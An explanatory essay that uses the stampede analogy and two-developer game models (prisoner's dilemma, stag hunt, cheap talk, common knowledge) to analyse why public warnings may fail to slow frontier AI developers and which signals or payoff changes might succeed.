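# The Stampede Analogy for AI Races: Why Warnings May Not Slow Developers and Which Signals Might

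## The stampede comparison and the ideas needed to analyse it

The stampede analogy compares companies building artificial intelligence (AI) to people in a running crowd, to explain why they keep accelerating even when many of the people in charge think the speed is dangerous. It concerns frontier developers, the firms and state projects that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Social scientists call their predicament a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all held back, but each still has a reason not to. The analogy adds that telling the participants about the danger may do very little to get them out of it.

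Imagine a crowd running down a narrow street. By now it hardly matters what set it off, because each person has reason enough to run in the people running behind. Anyone who stops alone goes under their feet. All of them would be safer walking, and most would probably agree if there were time to ask. Then someone shouts "Stampede!" The shout is accurate, but the runners can already see that they are in a stampede, and the word gives nobody grounds to expect that the next person will stop. So they run on. (Real crowd disasters often involve crushing more than running, but the argument needs only the idealised crowd.)

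### From the crowd to the developers

In the analogy, running stands for fast development and for the safety work that developers skip to go faster. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how one company's running leads others to run. Suppose finishing first is worth more than finishing second, and second more than third. If one company moves money from safety testing into faster development, its expected rank rises and the others' expected ranks fall. Each of the others can recover by making the same cut. Once all have made it, their ranks are about the same as before, but their systems are riskier. The cuts can continue until winning is barely worth having even for the winner.

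A developer that slows down alone risks being trampled. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that if a chief executive refuses to release the next system until someone has solved the problem of controlling it, the company goes out of business, the investors fire the chief executive, and no good comes of it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed a small version of this pressure in a race game, where paired players chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind.

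The harm from falling behind in an AI race is less certain than the stampede comparison suggests. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers to a market can copy the leader's research and wait for clearer regulations, and that some researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that held for AI, a developer that slipped to second place might suffer only minor harm, which would remove much of the reason to race.

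The shout in the analogy is a warning, which here means a public statement that the race is dangerous and should slow. It doesn't commit the speaker to anything. There were many such warnings in 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that racing at all costs looks absurd to anyone who has taken in the stakes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, who also works at OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. These warnings come from people near the front of the crowd rather than bystanders, and their companies are still racing.

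A runner in a stampede might stop on seeing other people slow down. AI developers have trouble showing each other that they have slowed, because a rival that has deliberately slowed its work can look, from outside, much like one with nothing ready to release. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic attached two conditions when it floated a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June 2026. The leading labs would have to take part, and there would have to be a credible way to show that they had slowed. The second condition corresponds to seeing other runners slow down, and a warning does not provide that evidence.

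### Who the parties are, and what Race and Hold mean

Unlike a stampeding crowd of strangers with seconds to act, AI development has few leading parties, whose heads know one another and have months to talk. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, thinks people give these differences too little weight. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what exactly the difficulty is, given that four of the people supposedly driven by arms-race forces themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. The four are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models.

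Treating each company as a single runner is a simplification. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signers include Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment (Fortune, 2026). But a company's schedule is not set by its chief scientist's signature, or by those of several hundred engineers. The statement describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

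Governments, above all those of the United States and China, have two roles in the race. A government can change the race among its own companies by imposing the same rules on all of them, but it is also a runner itself, competing with other governments. These roles conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how officials might come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival, and notes that opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* finds American labs at odds with the American authorities, and America at odds with China. In the same article, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that labs wanting to slow down can do so without anyone's approval. Amodei answers that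 a joint slowdown needs at least a waiver from competition law, because regulators could otherwise treat it as collusion. Each has a point, since Sacks is talking about one lab slowing down by itself and Amodei about labs slowing down together.

A developer can Race, pushing capabilities as fast as possible, or Hold, keeping to a slower pace that leaves time for safety work. These two choices cover most of what it can decide about speed. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* describes a case in which OpenAI decides that its next model needs six more months of safety testing, while Anthropic or Google carries on at full speed. Askell and colleagues give a fuller list of what responsible development requires. A company tests safety and security while it is still building the system, studies the likely social effects before release, delays the release if the evidence is not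 good enough, and is willing to abandon a project. They treat responsible development as a yes-or-no matter only to keep the analysis simple, though it comes in degrees, and the same is true of the choice between Race and Hold.

Developers can hold without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses "pacing" to mean deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve. Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is hard to reconcile with Russell's report in Noema that Amodei and Hassabis both want to stop and will do so only if everyone else agrees.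 In writing, Amodei asks for slower progress. Holding also leaves room for competition. Askell and colleagues observe that companies that all keep up a decent level of safety work can still compete as hard as they like over research and products.

### Payoffs, equilibria and two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the crowd's situation precisely. A *payoff* is how good an outcome is for a party, counting everything the party cares about. A commuter can reasonably take a slow road for the view, because the view is part of the payoff. A developer's payoff likewise includes revenue, prestige, and whatever its leaders feel about the survival of everyone else. Askell and colleagues mostly model companies as seeking only profit. They say they do not believe this, but use it as a worst case because a company's other motives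 will usually push it towards more care.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched to the left alone would gain nothing and risk a collision. Everyone driving on the left is another, so a situation can have several equilibria. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. A running crowd is in equilibrium because each runner would fare worse by stopping alone, even though they are all in danger. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a theoretical paper on labour markets and AI governance, concludes that, under its assumptions, acceleration by everyone is the only equilibrium in AI development, although coordinated restraint would be better for every actor, including the one that would have won the race.

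A *dominant choice* is one that is best for a party whatever the others do. At a seated concert, standing is dominant for anyone who cares mainly about the view, because it gives a clear view if the others sit and is the only way to see anything if they stand. So everyone stands, sees no better than before, and gets sore legs. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which Race is dominant for each party although all would prefer everyone holding to everyone racing. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Both inform, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

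In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can bring down a stag if both keep to their posts, and either can catch a hare alone. Each values the stag more than a hare, but waiting alone for a stag brings nothing home. A hunter should therefore stay if he trusts the other to stay, and go after a hare if he suspects the other has done so. In the AI version, Hold is best if the others hold and Race is best if they race. The game has no dominant choice and two equilibria, a good one in which all hold and a bad one in which all race. Some writers call it an assurance game because each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

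A literal stampede is a stag hunt. Running wins no prize, so a person in a walking crowd has no reason to run, and if everyone could be sure that everyone else would walk, nobody would need to run. AI development may differ because there may be a prize for getting ahead. A company that raced while its rivals held back might take the market, and if it wants the market more than it fears the added danger, it will race however firmly the others have promised to hold back. Journalists tend to call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did in July 2026. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) and the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* both dispute that label. A 2023 essay in Time instead compares the race to a crowd on thin ice, and Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares it to a contest over a Trojan horse.

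The same choice arises in defining a collective action problem. In an older definition, each person gains by not cooperating regardless of what the others do, which makes racing the dominant strategy. Askell and colleagues deliberately weaken this condition to "given what we expect others will do". Under their definition, a change in expectations can be enough to change whether someone cooperates.

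### Common knowledge and cheap talk

Expectations depend on what people know about one another. Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a manager emails each member of staff separately that the office closes at noon, they all know it, but none can be sure that the others do. If the manager announces it at a meeting they all attend, it becomes common knowledge. Grace (2021) explains the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that a fire alarm mainly makes it common knowledge that leaving is now acceptable, so nobody has to be the only one making a fuss over a faint smell of smoke. On this view, the alarm does little to inform people of a fire.

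The best defence of warnings is that they can create common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and a statement with over a thousand signatures plausibly does that. But the runners in the street already have common knowledge of the stampede. They lack common knowledge that if one of them stops, the others will too. A fire alarm does not have this problem, because a person who leaves a burning building is safer even if nobody else leaves.

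*Cheap talk* is a message that requires no sacrifice to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. It can still be useful when the speaker has nothing to gain by misleading the listener. Two friends who lose each other in a department store can agree by phone to meet at the main entrance, and each will believe the other because neither gains by lying. Opponents have less reason to believe a poker player who announces a strong hand, because the player could gain by deceiving them. Similarly, a developer that meant to race might gain a good deal if its rivals believed that it was about to hold. Some listeners already doubt that the warnings are sincere. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's June proposal did not look like a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei probably wanted to keep going at full speed.

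Some people give up money to issue a warning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the race, gave up unvested shares, according to Financial Express. That sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon believes the warning, but OpenAI and Google can't infer from it whether Anthropic will slow down.

### Two claims in one analogy

The analogy combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that warnings alone do not coordinate developers, because a developer that believes a warning will usually keep racing. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* derives a result of this kind, in which two labs can fail to act together despite compelling evidence of danger. The claim would be wrong if warnings often convinced developers that racing would be bad for them even if their rivals kept racing. Similarly, a runner in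 a stampede who learns that the street ends at a cliff has a reason to stop regardless of what the people behind do.

The other claim is that a different signal can slow developers where a warning cannot. The candidates include promises that take effect only if rivals make them too, actions that a developer intending to race would lose too much by imitating, and inspection by outsiders. The Time essay expressed hope for measures of this sort, namely commitments that others can see being kept and agreements between governments. But the failure of warnings is not evidence that any of these would succeed. If developers are in a stag hunt, a believable sign that the others will hold back is enough to make holding back the best choice. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma played once, racing remains the best choice despite that sign, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing,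 would help.

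## Which game AI developers are playing

Writers on AI disagree over whether the leading companies and countries are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A small model with two developers helps show where they disagree.

### A model with two developers

Two developers each choose Race or Hold without knowing the other's choice. If there is no catastrophe, a developer that races while the other holds wins and gets 100, the loser gets 20, and developers that make the same choice tie and get 60 each. In a catastrophe, such as losing control of a powerful AI system, both get 0. These numbers are invented, so how they compare matters more than their size.

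The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both hold, p1 if only one races, and p2 if both race. A developer's expected payoff is its prize multiplied by the chance of no catastrophe. When both hold, each expects 95% of 60, or 57. When only one races, it expects 100 × (1 − p1) and the other expects 20 × (1 − p1). When both race, each expects 60 × (1 − p2).

| | p1 = 20%, p2 = 40% | p1 = 50%, p2 = 70% | p1 = 50%, p2 = 90% |
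|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 57 each | 57 each | 57 each |
| One races | racer 80, other 16 | racer 50, other 10 | racer 50, other 10 |
| Both race | 36 each | 18 each | 6 each |
| Game | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt | Hold is dominant |

At the lower risks, with p1 at 20% and p2 at 40%, a developer gets 80 by racing and 57 by holding if the other developer holds. If the other races, it gets 36 by racing and 16 by holding. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 36 each, though they would have got 57 each if both had held. Even a perfectly reliable promise from the other developer to hold wouldn't change this, because racing would still bring 80 rather than 57.

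With p1 at 50% and p2 at 70%, a developer gets 50 by racing and 57 by holding if the other holds. If the other races, it still does better by racing, getting 18 rather than 10. Each developer therefore wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this a stag hunt, so a believable promise to hold would be useful.

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when p1 rises above 43%, because 100 × (1 − p1) then falls below 57. This threshold does not depend on p2. If p2 in the first example rose from 40% to 70%, a developer would still do better by racing, by 80 to 57 against a holder and by 18 to 16 against a racer. So a developer could believe that an all-out race would probably end in disaster and still be in a prisoner's dilemma, if it thought that one fast company among careful ones would be fairly safe. To turn that developer's game into a stag hunt, a warning would have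 to convince it that a single racer is dangerous.

Hold becomes dominant if it is also the better reply to a racer, which requires 20 × (1 − p1) to be greater than 60 × (1 − p2). The second racer must therefore cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe to less than a third of what it was with one. If p1 is 50%, p2 must be above 83%. If p2 is 90%, a developer facing a racer gets 10 by holding and 6 by joining in. A warning alone would then be enough, because a developer that believed it would hold whatever its rival planned, like a runner in the stampede who learns that the street ends at a cliff.

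(There is one more possibility. If p1 were 20% and p2 were 80%, each developer would want to race only if the other held. Game theorists call this Chicken, after two drivers heading straight at each other. It takes an odd pattern of risk, in which the first racer is fairly safe and the second is close to fatal.)

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely, four of which are changes to payoffs in the table. Cooperation becomes more likely as the payoff from everyone holding rises, the loss from holding alone shrinks, the gain from racing alone shrinks, and the outcome of everyone racing gets worse. The fifth is trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate. They point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. For example, trust alone would solve the stag hunt in the second column but would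 not help with the prisoner's dilemma in the first. They do not say which column AI companies are in, and they call it an open question whether an AI race will produce a collective action problem at all.

### How bad a catastrophe would be, and how much of it holding prevents

The most questionable number in the model is the 0 for catastrophe, which makes the end of the world only 20 points worse than coming second. That number fits a company that cares only about profit, because a company that no longer exists earns nothing, whatever the cause. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes this about its two firms, and adds that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to slow down.

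A chief executive who expected to die in the catastrophe would probably set its payoff well below 0. At −200, the payoffs in the first example become 47 each if both hold, 40 for a lone racer, −24 for the developer left behind, and −44 each if both race. Each developer now does better by holding, whatever the other does, although none of the probabilities has changed. Two people who assign the same probability to disaster can therefore disagree about which game they are in.

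*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the forum essay from August 2026, bases its argument on a comparison between building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and nobody building it. Call the value of winning with the AI under control W, and the loss if control fails D. Building alone is better than nobody building only if the chance of failure is below W ÷ (W + D). That limit is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thought the chance of doom would have to be well above 50% before mutual restraint made sense. Under this formula, even a limit of 50% requires disaster to be no worse than winning is good, which few people believe.

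The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and infers that cooperation should be possible by their own estimates. This inference is weaker than it looks because the formula assumes that not building removes the danger entirely. Developers that hold are still building, but more slowly, and the two-developer model leaves them with a 5% risk. If one developer racing alone raised that risk to 10%, a developer would have to value catastrophe at below −660 before holding became the better response to another developer that holds. An executive who puts the risk at 10% has not said how far it would fall at a slower pace, and one who thinks it is 10% at any speed has no safety reason to hold. Grace's 2023 essay in TIME includes how much going slower improves safety among the facts that decide what kind of game this is.

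### What winning is worth

A bigger prize favors racing. If a sole winner got 200 instead of 100, racing past a holder would be the better choice until p1 reached 71.5%. People who see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma usually have a prize like this in mind. For many of them the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind for good. On that view, a treaty seems unrealistic, because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see what it could gain by building AGI first.

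Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, weigh the prize against the danger in a single inequality. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to arrive gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. A country on the normal path has some chance x of beating an accelerated rival, so accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

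(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if the left side is smaller than c. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0, the left side is 40, so the danger has to cost each country more than 40. If the slower country would still win four times in ten, the left side drops to 8, and a much smaller danger is enough. Much therefore depends on how far skipping safety work really improves a developer's chance of winning, which is a different matter from how much winning is worth. Despite their title, Abraham and colleagues leave open which side of the inequality the United States and China are on.

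*Against racing to AGI* disputes the size of the prize. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. (The numbers only rank the outcomes.) The paper first lowers the payoff for a two-sided race from 2 to 1, because of dangers such as war and misuse. This leaves a prisoner's dilemma, for the same reason that raising p2 does. It then lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because a small lead might never become decisive and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. If the other country holds, racing is now no better than holding, though it is still never worse. Finally, the paper raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, would reduce the dangers further.

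Only the last change produces a stag hunt, and it is also the easiest to challenge because it assumes restraint would bring the benefits of agreements that nobody has made yet. The second change is better supported, though it depends on guesses about security and about how suddenly AI will improve. Askell and colleagues observe that AI could be a perpetual race with no finish line, in which case whoever came first would have to keep defending the lead.

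In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive advantage, but argue that this makes racing more dangerous. A nuclear power that expected the winner's AI to disable its deterrent might attack the winner's data centres before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's army would also be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

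All three dangers threaten a country that races alone, so they raise p1, as the argument requires. But the same assumption also raises the prize, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They show that a decisive prize is compatible with a stag hunt, but whether it makes one likely depends on probabilities they do not give.

### If the other side is already racing

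The boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt depends only on how a developer does against a rival that holds, so the loser's payoff of 20 doesn't affect it. That payoff does affect whether a warning alone could ever be enough. If losing were as bad as catastrophe, the loser would get 0. A developer facing a racer would then do better by racing than by holding, unless catastrophe was certain, so Hold could not be dominant. Katzke and Futerman assume roughly this about states. A state that cares above all about survival counts being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case, along with human extinction. Such a state needs to know what its rival will do, however alarming the warning.

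The game also depends on how much danger a second racer adds. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once one has accelerated, the other adds no further danger by following, so it always follows and Hold is never dominant. The August 2026 essay has the same feature because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause the disaster. In the discussion below the essay, its author accepts that if a loser's AI could also cause a disaster, there could be a range of risk levels at which both sides pause without any assurance.

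*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds such a range in its model of a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose to race or to pause for safety. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins after pausing has none. In one case, the states are equally capable, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. The paper's formulas then imply that both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless of what the other does. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

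These results suggest that a state with quite ordinary views about extinction is not in a prisoner's dilemma. They depend heavily on the 15% figure and on the assumption that pausing reduces the risk to zero. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. The paper is also not independent of the others on its side. One of its contributors also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, and two work for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025.

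Roussel and colleagues also cover unequal rivals, which the two-developer model leaves out. When one state is well ahead, it may want to pause while the state behind wants to race, because racing is its only real chance of overtaking. They call this outcome Subversion. Both states understand the danger, and trust would not help because the leader would be right to expect the other to race.

### Races that take years

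AI companies decide whether to race with each new model, and they can react to what the others did last time. Repeated decisions can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two companies holds back as long as the other does, but races permanently once the other has raced. A company that races first gains in the short term, but it then faces a permanent race that leaves it worse off than if both had kept holding back.

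Abraham and colleagues apply this to AGI by assuming that it could arrive by chance in any round and end the game. If arrival in any one round is unlikely enough, the threat works, provided that both countries earn more along the way by holding than by racing. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds are left in which to punish cheating, and a country that cheats could soon win the prize. This is the strongest reason to doubt that restraint would last. Aschenbrenner says "breakout" is too easy, meaning that a country could keep to an agreement until near the end and then sprint. Ash argues that a country hit by nuclear missiles can fire back, but one that has just lost the race to superintelligence cannot retaliate by starting to build its own.

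A repeated race can also go well without any threat, if the danger is high enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms continuously choose how fast to improve their AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk rises, or at least does not fall, as the gap grows. When the danger is low, the firms race, and keeping pace with safety together is not an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria. At high levels, only keeping pace is.

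These three regions are much the same as those in the table, but here the firms want only money. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is too far ahead of safety stops and waits, even though this lets its rival catch up. When the two are level and not too far beyond the safe limit, both wait for safety to catch up. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but the firms could still end up racing even if safety advanced at almost their top speed of development. Unlike real firms, the firms in this model can see exactly where the safe limit is. They can also see each other's progress, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder when firms can hide their newest systems for a while.

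*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding risks that build up on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

### Developers who disagree about the danger

Both developers in the table believe the same probabilities, but real developers may disagree about them, and this may be the biggest obstacle to treating the race as a stag hunt.

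A developer who thinks racing adds no danger puts both p1 and p2 at 5%. On those estimates, a lone racer expects 95 and the developer left behind expects 19. If both race, each expects 57, the same as if both hold. Racing is therefore this developer's dominant strategy, and it loses nothing if everyone races, so it sees no collective action problem to solve.

A rival who believes the risks in the second column, 50% and 70%, would prefer to hold if the sceptic also held. But it knows that the sceptic will race, and it expects 18 from racing against a racer and 10 from holding, so it races too. One sceptic is enough to keep both racing, and a warning that reaches only the developer who is already worried makes no difference. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they leave differing perceptions out of their model, and Askell and colleagues expect cautious companies to lose confidence in cooperation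 when their rivals take the risks less seriously.

Company leaders' statements do not show who is a sceptic. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Altman calls the chance of doom "not zero" and Hassabis calls it probably non-negligible, which is consistent with almost any game. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026. But a joint slowdown also appeals to developers in a prisoner's dilemma, and a statement of support does not show what a company would do once the others had slowed down.

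Coordinated restraint is harder with more developers. If each rival has a 90% chance of holding back, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two rivals but only 35% with ten. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder to achieve with more players, citing an early race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A pause by the leaders also gives trailing companies time to catch up, including some that may not have joined any agreement.

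### Where the stampede comparison fits badly

Unlike people in a stampede, the heads of AI companies can negotiate, which makes Grace's question hard to dismiss: if Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk talked and all decided they wanted to pause, would it really not happen? Grace thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to police the agreement. One of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Grace also asks what problem China would pose, and whether its leader would refuse to talk or the executives have nothing he wants.

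Four players in a stag hunt who can talk should be able to coordinate fairly easily, since nobody gains by breaking an agreement that the others are keeping. AI developers' failure to coordinate is some evidence that at least one of them is not in a stag hunt. Another explanation is that the decision is not really theirs. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis owe their power partly to people who expect progress, and could lose it by stopping. If so, the players are the companies and their funders, whose payoffs may be very different from those of four people who fear for their lives. Grace notes in TIME that private and public payoffs differ. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to the researchers and investors involved.

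The same essay also compares the race to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore, a prize that a stampede lacks. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, he could probably sprint more carefully than Bob, and Bob might be about to go. The sprinting creates the danger, and one sprinter may be enough to drown everyone. The comparison also allows for vanity, since each person can believe that the ice is safer under his own feet. It doesn't specify how thick the ice is, though. If the ice would probably hold a single sprinter, and the first across keeps most of the riches, the crowd is in a prisoner's dilemma.

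Grace's other comparison, to a Trojan horse, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Several cities are hauling wooden horses through their gates, each determined to get one inside before its enemies do. The horses may hold treasure or soldiers. That other cities are doing this is no evidence that it is wise. Likewise, the fact that many companies are racing to build AI does not prove that racing is in their interest.

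This corrects a mistake in the stampede analogy, which assumes that running is each person's best choice. But the horse comparison makes holding look too attractive. Soldiers hidden in a rival city's horse would sack that city and perhaps leave yours alone, whereas an AI that escaped a rival's control could harm everyone. A developer that holds is therefore still in danger from its rivals, and in the two-developer model it still faces p1.

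Runners in a stampede know they are in one, but some AI developers may sincerely doubt that they are in danger, so they could learn something from a warning. Suppose a warning persuaded the sceptic in the earlier example that the risks were 50% and 70%. Neither developer would yet have a reason to hold first, but they would now be in a game where a believable promise could get both to hold.

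## Why agreeing about the danger does not settle what each developer does

A public message could change a developer's decision in four ways. It could change how dangerous the developer thinks racing is (its estimates of p1 and p2 in the two-developer model), what the developer thinks its rival believes about the danger, or what it expects the rival to do. It could also change the payoffs, as a law that fines racers would.

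A warning mainly affects whether people believe in the danger. When Pachocki calls racing at all costs absurd, a listener at Google learns something about the risk and about Pachocki, but not whether OpenAI will delay its next training run.

### What a warning changes in each game

Suppose a warning persuades both developers in the prisoner's dilemma that racing is ten percentage points riskier than they had thought, raising p1 to 30% and p2 to 50%. Racing still scores higher than holding, by 70 to 57 if the other developer holds and by 30 to 14 if the other races. Both developers therefore keep racing, even though they now agree about the danger.

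In the stag hunt, with p1 at 50% and p2 at 70%, a developer gets 57 if both hold, 50 for racing alone, 10 for holding alone and 18 if both race. Let q be the probability it assigns to its rival holding. Holding is then worth 57q + 10(1 − q), and racing is worth 50q + 18(1 − q). Holding is better if

7q > 8(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 8/15, or about 53%. The 7 is what a developer gives up by racing past a rival that holds, and the 8 is what it gives up by holding against a racer.

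A developer that accepts the warning still does not know what q is. It may learn from a statement like *Pacing the Frontier* that its rival accepts the warning too, which rules out the possibility that the rival will race because it sees no danger. But a rival that sees the danger will also race if its own q is below 53%, and its q depends on what it expects the first developer to do. So the two can agree about p1 and p2, know that they agree, and still both race because each expects the other to.

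A more alarming warning does help in a stag hunt. If both estimates rise by five points, to 55% and 75%, the payoffs become 57, 45, 9 and 15, and the q that a developer needs falls from 53% to 33%. But the warning does not give a developer more trust in its rivals, so one that has watched them race on every previous model, and puts q at 10%, will still race.

Changing the payoffs works even if developers don't trust each other. A fine for racing would make Hold dominant if it were worth more than 8 in the original stag hunt, or more than 23 in the original prisoner's dilemma. A warning might persuade a legislature to impose such a fine, but the developers would then be responding to the fine rather than the warning.

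In a symmetric two-player game like this one, game theorists call an equilibrium *risk-dominant* if its choice is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to do either thing. It is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. Against such an opponent, holding is worth 33.5 and racing is worth 34, so racing is risk-dominant, even though both developers would get about three times as much if both held. The margin is tiny and the numbers are invented, so it matters little which choice is risk-dominant in this example. With the extra five points of danger, holding becomes risk-dominant, by 33 to 30.

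### Why a promise to slow down can carry no information

The developers could tell each other that they will hold. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such talk should achieve nothing, even in a stag hunt. A developer does better if its rival holds, whether it means to hold itself (57 rather than 10) or to race (50 rather than 18). It has a reason to say "I will slow down" either way, so the rival learns nothing from hearing it. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), a laboratory test of the argument, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do".

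A developer whose promise to hold succeeded would want to keep it, because 57 is more than 50. But the developer may doubt that its rival will believe the promise, and so plan to race as a precaution. It loses nothing by promising to hold anyway.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two conditions that together make a statement of intent highly believable. The statement is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Two friends who lose each other in a department store can rely on talk because "I'm going to the main entrance" meets both conditions. In a prisoner's dilemma, "I will hold" meets neither. In a stag hunt, the same statement is self-committing but not self-signalling, which is Aumann's objection.

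It is hard to see how the promise could become self-signalling in an AI race. A developer that meant to race would have to prefer a rival that races to one that holds, but a rival that holds is easier to beat and adds less to the danger. Farrell and Rabin mention a way round this in their discussion of price-fixing, though it takes more than talk. If a firm that broke its word faced a punishment that left it worse off than if it had never promised, only a sincere firm would make the promise.

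Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument persuasive but doubt its conclusion. In their version, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. A hunter would have to be at least 87.5% sure of the other to hunt stag, compared with 53% for the developers, yet Farrell and Rabin still suspect that talking would help a good deal. They also point to competition law. When one firm tells another "you cut your output, and I'll cut mine", it wants the other to comply whether or not it will do so itself, so the offer has the same flaw as a promise to hold. Competition authorities still disapprove of such talk between rivals, presumably because they think it works. The waiver that Amodei has asked for would let developers have roughly this kind of conversation.

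### How fear of a determined racer spreads

A developer may also worry that its rival would race no matter what, or that the rival has the same worry about it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) described this predicament during the Cold War in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply a small chance of attack into a large one. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), which tells of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to, and so on.

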